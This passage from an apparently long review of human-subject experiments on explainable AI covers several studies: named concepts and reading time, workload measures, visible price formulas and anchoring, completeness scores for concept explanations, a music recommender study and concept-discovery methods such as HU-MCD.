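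Part of this sixfold difference arises because participants had to use every chunk to reach the answer but could scan past rules that did not apply to their alien. The result therefore does not show that a concept inherently takes six times as long to process as a line. Each named chunk also adds a line, but at about one second per line, this accounts for little of the six seconds.

A concept in an ordinary concept-based explanation can add much less than six seconds. In the photo study, each additional concept on the checklist seems to have added a little over one second. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but much of the gap is probably due to familiarity. People in the photo study already knew what a bucket was and only had to look for one. People in the alien task had never seen "windy" used to mean checking the news or coughing, so they had to find the definition,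 apply it to the alien and use the result in another rule.

None of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, and Lage and colleagues think that people stayed accurate by taking more time. Their pilot studies support this, because accuracy was much lower when the researchers asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit. A doctor with two minutes per patient might therefore make more mistakes with a complex explanation, even though the participants in these experiments only slowed down.

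In the experiment on the size of explanations, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. A user who corrects a concept in a bottleneck model has the same kind of question, namely whether the prediction would change. The software can compute the answer immediately, so the user doesn't have to do what was probably the hardest of the experiment's three tasks.

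### Why naming a concept slowed people down

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the chunks had no names. Both research reports had predicted that named chunks would save time, because they replace long, repeated conditions with a single word. The explanations had three chunks on average, so naming added roughly three to four seconds per chunk. Narayanan and colleagues had already noticed that people seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones.

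Lage and colleagues suggest that the named version was harder to scan because people had to read two lines for a named chunk, one with its definition and one that used it, but only one long line for an unnamed chunk. For example, if the alien is coughing and the chunk is written out, the reader can search the rules for "coughing" and find the relevant ones directly. If the chunk is named, the reader finds the definition of "windy" and then has to search again for "windy". If this is the cause, highlighting the relevant terms might remove much of the extra difficulty. The researchers propose this but did not test it.

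The design of the experiment also gave names little chance to be useful. Each named chunk appeared only twice in the rules, and the next question brought a new alien with new rules. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that learning a definition takes *d* seconds, using the name takes *r* seconds each time, and working out the unnamed combination takes *u* seconds each time. After *n* uses, the named version has taken *d* + *nr* seconds and the unnamed version *nu*. Naming saves time when

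*n* > *d* / (*u* − *r*)

As an invented example, if the definition takes 8 seconds, each use of the name takes 2 and each use of the full combination takes 4, the two versions take the same total time after four uses, and the name saves time from the fifth use onwards. In the experiment, people may have needed to work out each chunk only once or twice before its definition no longer helped.

Naming a concept should therefore be worthwhile when people use it many times. The six concepts in Bogani and colleagues' email study appeared with every email, so participants who learned "attachment interaction" could use it throughout the session. SpLiCE can use a different handful of concepts for each image, so its readers would have little chance to practise any one of them. The method depends on readers already knowing the words.

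Familiar concepts can help from the first use, because their *d* is close to zero. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster at simulation, if people could recognise what the concepts stood for. "Windy" is a familiar word but a poor name for coughing or checking the news, because its usual meaning doesn't help and may mislead the reader. The alien experiments are good evidence that arbitrary new concepts take extra effort on first use, but much weaker evidence against naming a combination that the reader already thinks of as one thing.

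### How researchers measure the load

Response time includes everything a person does between seeing a question and answering it. Twenty easy items might take as long as four interacting ones, but only the interacting ones would strain working memory much. Lage and colleagues also asked participants to rate how hard each explanation was to use, and they mostly rated the slower ones as harder. But Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may have just disliked the explanations that slowed them down.

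The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a standard questionnaire for measuring perceived workload. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can report the scales separately or combine them into one index from 0 to 100.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, used it in a study of 213 people who tried to soft-boil eggs in a simulated cooker. The cooker had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An AI system recommended values that were slightly wrong, and people had up to five attempts per egg to correct them. They cooked three eggs with only the recommendation, then three with an added explanation of which settings to adjust and which to leave alone. Depending on the group, the explanation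 was a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text.

People cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without an explanation and 54% with one. With an explanation, they also reported less mental demand (58.6 points instead of 64.8) and less effort (57.7 instead of 64.3), even though they had more to read. The explanation's format made no significant difference. An explanation can thus save more mental work than it adds, at least when it tells people directly what to pay attention to. This explanation was also a light load by any of the standards above, with six settings sorted into "adjust" and "leave alone".

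The order of the tasks weakens this result. Everybody first cooked without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. People may also have remembered the task as less demanding because they had just done better at it. The study did not record how long people took, which might have shown whether the explanations also saved time.

The combined index did not change significantly even though several of its parts improved, possibly because of how it was scored. Average ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration fell by a total of 20.5 points, while performance ratings, where higher numbers mean better performance, rose by 17. If the researchers added the performance ratings without reversing them, that rise would have cancelled most of the fall in the other three. The separate scales are probably a better guide here than the index.

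A more direct way to measure load is to give people a secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone, while they work on the main one. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves them little spare capacity. Neither Lage and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues used this method, but it could help explain the six seconds per chunk. People may have spent that time searching the rules for definitions or trying to keep several definitions in mind. Keeping definitions in mind should interfere with responses to the tone more than searching for them does. Knowing which one took the time would help a designer, because highlighting and a better layout can shorten a search, while a reader with too much to remember needs fewer new concepts or more familiar ones.

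## How the number of factors shown affects predictions and decisions

A shorter explanation can be easier to read without helping people predict the model's output or make good decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

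People predicted the model's output best when they could see a formula with only two features. But they did not follow that model more closely than one with eight hidden features, and in three of the four experiments a visible formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

### One model presented in four ways

The screen always listed eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. The model was a weighted sum, like most concept-based explanations, but with quantities in place of yes-or-no values. The version with two features was:

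price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The version with eight features kept these numbers and added a weight for each of the other six features. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only which features the model used. This made four groups, and a fifth group worked without a model.

The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups come from the presentation rather than the quality of the model's advice. But the short formula left out almost nothing of value, since each version explained 82% of the variation in prices, and a two-concept explanation of an image model would rarely be so complete.

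In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first three rows of the table show averages from the 2021 version of the paper for the ten ordinary apartments in the test. The last row shows the average estimate for an unusual apartment that the model priced at $1.5 million.

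| | 2 features, visible | 8 features, visible | 2 features, hidden | 8 features, hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the model | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Gap between own estimate and model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in estimating the real price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
| Estimate for the unusual apartment | $1.48m | $1.38m | $1.36m | $1.25m | – |

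People made twice as much error in predicting the model's output when they saw eight features instead of two. Those who saw all eight weights did slightly worse than those who saw none and had to rely on their impression from the practice round. To use the eight-feature formula properly, people had to multiply each value by its weight and add the results. They may also have been confused by the negative weight for total rooms, which was negative because the formula already counted bedrooms and bathrooms.

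List length made little difference to simulation accuracy in the photo study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, where software added up the weights. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but long weighted sums probably hinder prediction mainly when readers have to calculate them themselves.

### Following the model

People did not rely on the model more when they could predict its output better. The gap between their own estimates and the model's was about the same with two visible features as with eight hidden ones (*p* = 0.5). In this experiment, people shown the two-feature formula did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

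People would have made smaller errors if they had followed the two-feature formula. On the ten ordinary apartments, the formula was off by about $178,000 on average, based on the predictions and errors that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list, while people who had its help were off by $233,000. Having a model reduced people's errors by roughly $100,000, while the choice of presentation changed them by at most $16,000. Similarly, in Bogani and colleagues' email study, most of the gain came from the model's label and little from the concepts.

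A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. Participants' error in predicting the model's output was $12,000 with two visible features and between $20,000 and $26,000 in the other groups.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure of reliance. Participants first estimated all the prices alone, then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. "Weight of advice" is the distance a person moves divided by the distance they could have moved to match the model:

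weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the short visible formula and the long hidden one.

In a pilot for this experiment, however, people who had seen the short formula gave estimates closer to the model's predictions for new apartments, before seeing those predictions. They had probably learned how much the model adds for each bathroom and square foot, which is much harder with eight weights. Learning the formula helps when it is right, but people can also learn its faults.

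### Correcting the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in the test exposed such a fault. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size, so it priced this one at $1,516,000. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula priced it at $1,190,000.

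People who could see a formula stayed closer to the wrong price for the three-bathroom apartment, although the researchers had expected a visible formula to help people notice such errors. For the real apartment, their estimates were less accurate than those of people with a hidden model, and people with no model were the most accurate. The second experiment confirmed these results.

In the third experiment, however, showing the formulas did no measurable harm on either apartment. Participants looked at every apartment and committed to a price before they learned anything about the model.

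Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is information overload, by which they mean overload of visual attention, not of working memory. A display full of weights may distract people from the apartment itself, so that they overlook its unusual number of bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses about the model's prediction stayed on the screen. People who could see the short formula guessed accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, they had a high number in front of them.

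### How far the evidence supports overload

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload explanation. Participants used only the two-feature model and did not guess its prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of them saw a warning above the unusual apartments about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

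| | Model's price | Formula visible | Formula hidden | Visible, with warning | Hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula once again stayed about $110,000 closer to the wrong price than those who didn't, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole cause. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to a non-significant $50,000 for the smaller one.

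A difference can stop being significant without becoming smaller, so it helps to estimate the change itself. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of about $30,000 for each difference and about $43,000 for the change between them. The $110,000 reduction for the larger apartment is about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly convincing, but the $60,000 reduction for the smaller one is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

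These results could mean that people overlooked the bathrooms, or that some noticed all three and accepted the price because the formula seemed to justify it. The visible formula added $350,000 per bathroom, which gave people a reason for the high price that a hidden model did not. The warning would correct either mistake, because it asked people to take the odd layout into account. Recording where people looked or asking them to think aloud might have distinguished between the two explanations, but the researchers did neither.

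The comparison between two and eight features is a problem for the overload explanation. If more numbers on the screen made people overlook the bathrooms, the visible eight-feature formula should have misled people most on the three-bathroom apartment. But in the first two experiments, people stayed closest to the wrong price when they could see the two-feature formula. The effect of the number of features for this apartment was not significant in the first experiment (*p* = 0.29), borderline in the second (*p* = 0.045) and clear in the third (*p* = 0.001). The fourth experiment did not test this, because everyone had the two-feature model.

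However, people who saw all eight weights also strayed further from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, where the model usually deserved more trust. Some of their apparent success on the unusual apartment could therefore be due to a general tendency to ignore the model rather than greater alertness.

The evidence for overload is better for ordinary apartments. In both of the first two experiments, the group shown a visible model with eight features was worst at predicting the model's output, followed it least and made the largest errors about real prices. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their registered tests, although finding the same pattern twice strengthens it. The effect on decisions was also small, as the largest difference in price errors between the groups with a model was about 1% of the average price in the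 first experiment and 3% in the second.

### Trees, tables and hand calculation

Other experiments varied the size or form of the model itself. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people three small models to work through by hand and analysed the answers of 930. The models were a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions), a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability) and a neural network. The inputs were two to five meaningless numbers, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. After working out a model's output, participants had to say what it would be if one input changed slightly.

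| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Correct after a small change | 77% | 62% | 54% |

64% is a poor result for a weighted sum with at most five terms and a worksheet that set out every step, since guessing would give 50%. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, only about 27% of participants could do it. The true share may be higher, because some people who could do it will have made arithmetic mistakes. Still, the result suggests that even a short formula can be hard to use.

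Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model. In their example, an answer five levels down a tree takes 17 operations and one ten levels down takes 32. Participants took longer when a model needed more operations, but their accuracy fell clearly only for trees. The study covered too narrow a range to show that people can handle weighted sums of any length. The researchers dropped a planned version with ten inputs after pilot participants took too long.

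A tree's total size can also be a poor guide to the work it requires, because someone explaining one decision follows a single path and can ignore the other branches. With a weighted sum, they have to consider every concept that has a weight, since each could affect the total.

The format of a model can matter as well as its size. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared how well people understand models presented as tables, trees or rules. People answered questions most accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which set out conditions and outcomes in a grid. A later study, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, warns that methods that measure comprehensibility by size could produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible.

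### When the simpler chart is less useful

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) looked for a balance between simple and detailed charts. They asked 305 people to study and memorise charts explaining a model of house prices with 4, 8 or 12 features. The charts showed some features as a single bar for the weight, and others as a line graph of how the price changes with the feature.

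Reading time rose with the number of features, by an amount that depended on the type of chart. If the paper's logarithms are natural, each extra bar added about 5%, each straight-line graph about 7%, and a typical curved graph about 14%. Two explanations with eight features each could therefore take quite different amounts of time to read.

In the main study, 398 people saw either bars only, curves for all features, or a mixture. They read the bars and the mixture faster than the full set of curves and reproduced them better from memory. But when they could look at the chart while working out how a change in one feature would affect the price, they were most accurate with the curves and least accurate with the bars. Some complained that they had to do the maths themselves with the bars, whereas they could read the answer off a curve.

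The study compared kinds of chart, not just numbers of features, but it shows that an explanation can be quicker to read and easier to remember yet less useful for a particular question. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since most of the 1,858 people who started the main study failed the entry test, so curves might lose their advantage with the general public.

### Recent experiments with partial explanations

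Leaving something out of an explanation can save people time and also change how they use it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) ran two experiments with 474 people in total. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network in one experiment and corrected spelling and grammar in the other. An AI system made suggestions with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

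Partial explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. The benefit varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy thinking hard. De Jong and colleagues attribute it to critical thinking, because a partial explanation leaves people something to work out for themselves. If that is right, deleting minor concepts from a list might not have the same benefit, since it might leave people nothing to work out.

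*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) varied the number of features more directly. It measured how much an explanation improves predictions of a language model's answers to questions about a text. Showing the most important feature improved the predictions on average, but adding the second and third did not improve them further. Whole sentences from the text helped much more than isolated words, so the choice of unit again mattered more than the number of units. However, a range of one to three features is too small to suggest a limit, and the study tested predictions of the model's answers, not the quality of decisions made with its help.

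### From numbers to concepts

The apartment experiments gave people facts, such as the number of bathrooms, so they did not test whether people could recognise concepts, which people in the photo study often failed to do. A person or a model can wrongly judge whether a concept such as "striped chest" is present. For this reason alone, a long list of concepts could be harder to use than an equally long list of numbers.

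The arithmetic should be easier with yes-or-no concepts because readers have nothing to multiply. The bars that worked badly for people in the house-price study might therefore work quite well with yes-or-no concepts.

The danger of trusting a visible formula too much probably does carry over, at least for errors in the weights. A reader who sees that "sky" adds 1.3 points to "bedroom" might accept the prediction because the sum is correct, just as people may have accepted the price of the third bathroom. Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment is consistent with this: people who saw a list of ingredients corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw similar plates.

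A visible list of concepts lets readers check for errors in the concepts themselves, which they can't do with a hidden model. For example, a reader could see that a bottleneck model marked "striped chest" as absent when the photo plainly shows stripes. The apartment experiments had no such errors, since every input was correct and only the formula was wrong. Visible concepts could therefore help people catch wrong inputs but also make them more likely to accept wrong weights.

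Readers will catch a wrong concept only if they look at the photo, and a completed list does not make them look. Asking people for their own answer before showing the explanation might help. In the apartment experiment that used this order, visible formulas did no measurable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it. Both measures would be easy to test with concepts.

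## Complete explanations versus manageable ones

Hiding or deleting concepts saves readers work but withholds information about the model. In the 32-concept study, participants who chose between simplicity and correctness had a bar chart showing how correct the explanation was at each length. Readers of a shortened explanation usually don't have such a chart and may not know that anything is missing.

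### A score for completeness

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes scoring how complete a set of concepts is by measuring how much of a model's accuracy remains when the concepts are the only information available.

The calculation starts with how strongly each concept appears in each part of an input, such as a patch of a photo. Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network to reconstruct the model's internal numbers from these strengths. They feed the reconstruction into the model's remaining layers and check how often the resulting label is right:

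completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

A score of 0 means the concepts predict labels no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they predict labels as accurately as the full model.

Suppose a model sorts photos into ten types of scene and is right 90% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. The accuracies in the table are invented.

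| Concepts | Accuracy from the concepts | Completeness | Average gain per added concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 70% | 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 16 | 82% | 0.90 | 0.019 |
| 32 | 86% | 0.95 | 0.003 |

Each of the first four concepts adds about forty times as much to the score as each of the last sixteen. If a reader needs 1.2 seconds per concept, as the photo study suggests, the last sixteen take about 19 seconds per photo and yield four more correct labels per hundred. That isn't worth the extra time for someone sorting holiday photos, but it might be for someone checking a medical model.

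The number of concepts needed to explain a model depends heavily on the model's task. Yeh and colleagues used only four concepts to explain a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and reached a completeness of 0.97. The model was 90% accurate and guessing would give 50%, so the four concepts alone must have given the right label for about 89% of reviews. For a model that tells 50 kinds of animal apart, they used 53 concepts, after removing near-duplicates from an original 70.

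Someone shortening a list of concepts must also decide which to drop. Yeh and colleagues rank concepts with ConceptSHAP, which averages how much each one raises completeness when added to every possible combination of the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by direct effect on predictions. In the film reviews, one concept covered blunt criticism ("worst", "awful") and another milder negative wording ("not", "too"). Adding blunt phrases to reviews cut the model's average positivity score from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding milder ones cut it only to 0.36. Yet the milder concept contributed slightly more to completeness, perhaps because it appears in lukewarm reviews that contain no blunt criticism. Keeping only the concepts with the strongest direct effects could therefore mean dropping a more informative one.

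### Limits of the score

Adding concepts doesn't always bring diminishing returns. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept is present half the time, someone who knows seven out of eight can only guess the answer, so seven concepts have a completeness of 0 and eight have a completeness of 1. Real models are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why dropping a concept is riskier when concepts interact than in a weighted sum, where dropping one removes only its own contribution.

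An explanation can also have a high overall score but a serious gap in one class. If a model classifies photos of 50 species, with equal numbers of each, a concept that matters for only one species can change overall accuracy by at most two percentage points. The score that Yeh and colleagues define for each class is more useful to a user interested in that species.

The completeness score compares predicted labels with the true ones, so it doesn't directly show how often the concepts reproduce the model's own answers. If the model and the predictions made from the concepts are each right on 90% of photos but wrong on different ones, they disagree on 20% of photos, yet completeness is still 1. The "correctness" that Ramaswamy and colleagues charted compares the explanation with the model's predictions, so it is the better guide for someone trying to predict the model.

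The small neural network also receives an exact strength for every concept in every part of the input, while a reader sees only a few names and perhaps a weight beside each. A high score therefore doesn't mean that anyone will understand the explanation. The score is more useful as a warning, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users whose concepts score too low should label more of them.

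Researchers still know little about how the completeness and length of an explanation trade off for people. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which covers explanations that use typical examples from tables of data, calls for human experiments on this question.

### Merging instead of dropping

A designer can also shorten an explanation by merging similar items. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, studied this with reward functions, which are formulas that score how desirable each situation is for a robot or other automated agent. Their method looks for groups of situations that maximise

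*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* *I*(*X*; *Z*)

The first term measures how much information the groups *Z* contain about the reward *Y*. The second measures how much detail they keep about the original features *X*, and *β* sets the penalty for that detail. With a higher *β*, the method groups situations with similar rewards, so two map squares worth 9 and 10 points might become one "high-value" area.

In experiments with a navigation task and a task about collecting coloured samples, participants reported a higher workload when the groupings were more detailed. They showed poorer understanding when the groupings predicted the reward less precisely. One of the two measures of understanding showed this link only in the navigation task, and the researchers suspect this was because the other task used more complicated pictures. The results support a trade-off between keeping workload low and understanding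 well, but they don't identify a value of *β* that suits everyone.

### The music recommender study

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested whether people cope better with a moderate explanation than with a full one. They distinguished completeness from soundness, which is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. Completeness included how the system works as well as which features it uses, and they did not calculate a score for it.

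The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old and had no background in computer science. Each named five artists they would like to hear, and a working recommender then chose up to eight songs for them. It found 15 people with similar taste among 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, picked artists those people listened to, and used 100 decision trees to select songs based on features such as tempo, loudness and energy.

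Participants listened to the songs with explanations on paper beside them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. Everyone received a full list of the song features the system could use, but the rest of the material varied by group.

| Soundness / completeness | People | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
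|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | 4 | Sample of the actual trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium / medium | 5 | One simplified tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High / low | 4 | Sample of the actual trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low / high | 4 | Rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Kulesza and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements they made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones. People with the fullest explanations achieved three of the four highest scores, and most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. In the final questionnaire, only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the system chose songs.

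Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People in the two groups with high completeness mentioned more features that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). They also found the explanations more worth the effort than the other groups did.

People who received explanations with low soundness gave the three lowest ratings of trust. Their single-feature rules often gave loudness as the reason for recommending a song, which one participant found hard to believe. These people also doubted that their explanations covered everything important, although the explanations were among the most complete in the study.

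### How much weight the result can bear

With four or five people in each group, chance could easily have shaped the pattern. If the explanations had made no difference, a particular group of four would take at least three of the top four places about 2% of the time. But the researchers hadn't predicted that this group would do best, and the probability that at least one group would do this well is about 12%. Kulesza and colleagues present the study as qualitative, and its detailed observations are probably more useful than its ranking of the groups.

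The scoring may also favour fuller explanations, since people who read more facts have more correct statements to repeat. This can't be the whole reason for the high scores, because only one of the people given the fullest explanations said anything wrong in the final questionnaire.

The larger problem for concept-based explanations is that the study did not test whether people can use more concepts. Every group received the same list of song features, and completeness varied through the number of similar listeners, the system's confidence and the overview of the process. The two groups that did badly, including the one given medium explanations, both lacked the overview. Their poor results could come from this omission, in which case they would be weak evidence about moderate length. Participants rarely looked at the overview, but half of those who referred to it described the choice of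 artists correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet.

These differences make it easier to reconcile the result with the evidence for overload:

- **Time.** Participants had sessions of up to two hours for at most eight songs, while people in the photo study typically spent less than a minute on each photo.
- **Task.** They had to describe how the system worked, and an overview answers that question directly. In the apartment experiments, people had to predict a number, and six extra weights gave them more arithmetic to do.
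- **Kind of information.** Someone who learns how the recommender works can apply this to every song. A long list of weights may need fresh work for each case.

The music study also showed signs of overload. People who saw the actual decision trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. They focused much of their attention on the trees and looked at the overview of the process less often than people with the single-feature rule (0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4). The complicated trees may have drawn them away from the overview, which was simpler and more useful.

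Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though the list of features was complete. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) describes this as a general risk: people infer things that an explanation doesn't state and believe they understand a system in more detail than they do. Shortening a list of concepts leaves more gaps for such guesses. A label such as "8 of 37 concepts shown" would at least let readers know that the list is partial.

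### When a simplified explanation becomes inaccurate

Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users find a full explanation too much effort, designers should give up some soundness before they give up completeness. A larger experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gives reason for caution. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured highlight showed people where to look. The researchers moved the highlight so that it covered all of that stretch or only part of it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines.

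| Overlap between highlight and correct stretch | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the 100% and 85% groups could be chance, but accuracy was clearly lower in the 70% group, where nobody scored above 75%. An explanation that was mostly right was therefore almost useless for prediction. The task was hard even with a perfect highlight, since only 14 of the 51 people in that group could describe the pattern the AI used.

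In the music study, the people who received single-feature rules also had several other sheets, all accurate, while Baer and colleagues' participants had only the highlight. Lower soundness may therefore do limited harm when one part of a rich explanation is too simple, but much more when the reader depends on that part. If one concept in a list of three is wrong, the reader has little else to rely on.

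### Making complete sets of concepts easier to recognise

A set of concepts can account for most of a model's behaviour and still mean little to people. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), a 2023 method, automatically finds concepts in a model's activations and groups whatever they don't cover into a remainder. The contributions of the concepts and the remainder add up exactly to the model's score for a class, so the user can see how much the concepts leave unexplained.

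MCD's concepts were hard to tell apart, however. The method divides each image into a coarse grid, and the regions it highlights are blocks that often don't follow the edges of objects. The concepts it finds for one class also tend to look alike. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, kept the method's accounting but changed how it finds concepts. Their version, HU-MCD, works in four steps:

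1. The Segment Anything Model, which learned from outlines that people had drawn, cuts each image into objects, parts of objects and areas of background.
2. HU-MCD runs each segment through the model being explained. Older methods paste the segment onto a plain background, which can itself affect the model's response. HU-MCD instead uses a mask that makes the model's layers ignore the rest of the image.
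3. It groups segments that the model represents in similar ways, and each group becomes a concept.
4. It calculates how much each concept contributes to the class score, with a remainder as before.

In one study, 41 people saw a photo with one region highlighted, alongside five concepts from the same class, each represented by example images. They had to choose the concept the region belonged to. They also marked which concepts they could recognise and described these in one or two words. The comparison included ACE, an older method that also cuts images into segments but doesn't measure completeness.

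| | HU-MCD | MCD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 31.2% | 42.9% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 50.3% | 45.7% |
| Concepts recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.0% | 38.4% | 37.8% |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but matched only 31% of regions correctly, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. They could often recognise a concept but not tell it apart from the others. Completeness can hide this problem, because several similar concepts may each capture a little more of the model's behaviour while giving the reader almost no new information.

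The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports completeness for ten classes. HU-MCD found between 11 concepts (airliner) and 20 (police van) per class. Completeness scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 and averaged 0.70. Classes with more concepts tended to score higher, by about 0.012 per extra concept. These scores measure how much of the model's final weights for a class the concepts cover, while the 0.97 for film reviews measures how much accuracy the concepts preserve, so the two aren't comparable. The concepts still leave a substantial part of what determines the prediction unexplained.

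The supplement gives these scores only for HU-MCD, so we can't tell from them whether making the concepts clearer made the explanations less complete. In a separate test, Grobrügge and colleagues removed or added concepts in order of importance and measured the effect on the model's accuracy. HU-MCD performed as well as MCD or better, which suggests that making concepts easier for people to recognize didn't make the importance scores less faithful to the model.

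The user study is good evidence that people can tell these concepts apart, but it didn't test whether they can use all 11 to 20 of them to predict what the model will do. Participants compared five concepts at a time and never had to combine them. HU-MCD makes each concept easier to recognise but doesn't shorten the complete explanation.

Cutting the list to the most obvious concepts could also remove the most useful ones. One of HU-MCD's concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because many photos show someone holding the frog. An ordinary user might prefer to see only the frog's eyes and skin, but a developer looking for faults would want to know about the hands.

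### Connections between the details

Fuller explanations may satisfy people because they show how the facts fit together. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a system that reasons step by step to conclusions such as "this vessel is fishing illegally". They simplified its explanations in three ways: removing repetitions and trivial steps of logic, removing the rules that link facts to conclusions, or removing background knowledge.

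The researchers recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each person compared six pairs of explanations about weather or events at sea and rated both versions for qualities such as detail, completeness and trustworthiness. People generally rated the longer version higher, but they rated the full, unedited reasoning no better than the version without repetitions and trivial steps. 65% found nothing in the full reasoning that added to their understanding. Participants also disliked obvious facts, such as the statement in a heatwave explanation that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25.

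Participants particularly valued the linking rules. One described an explanation of fog that lacked them as "disjointed", because it listed conditions without explaining why they lead to fog. Blom and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depended more on coherence, meaning how well the causes fit together, than on whether an explanation was simple or complex. This conclusion rests largely on participants' comments. When the researchers compared a version that kept the rules with one that kept the background knowledge, 56% favoured the rules and the ratings did not differ significantly. Five people with a defence background gave similar answers overall but needed less background knowledge.

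A weighted list of concepts has few such connections. For example, a note that many bedroom photos include a window might explain why "sky" counts towards "bedroom" better than five more concepts would. But the study measured satisfaction, not how well people used the explanations. A coherent reason can also be false, and readers may then find it harder to doubt than a bare number.

### Delivering detail in stages

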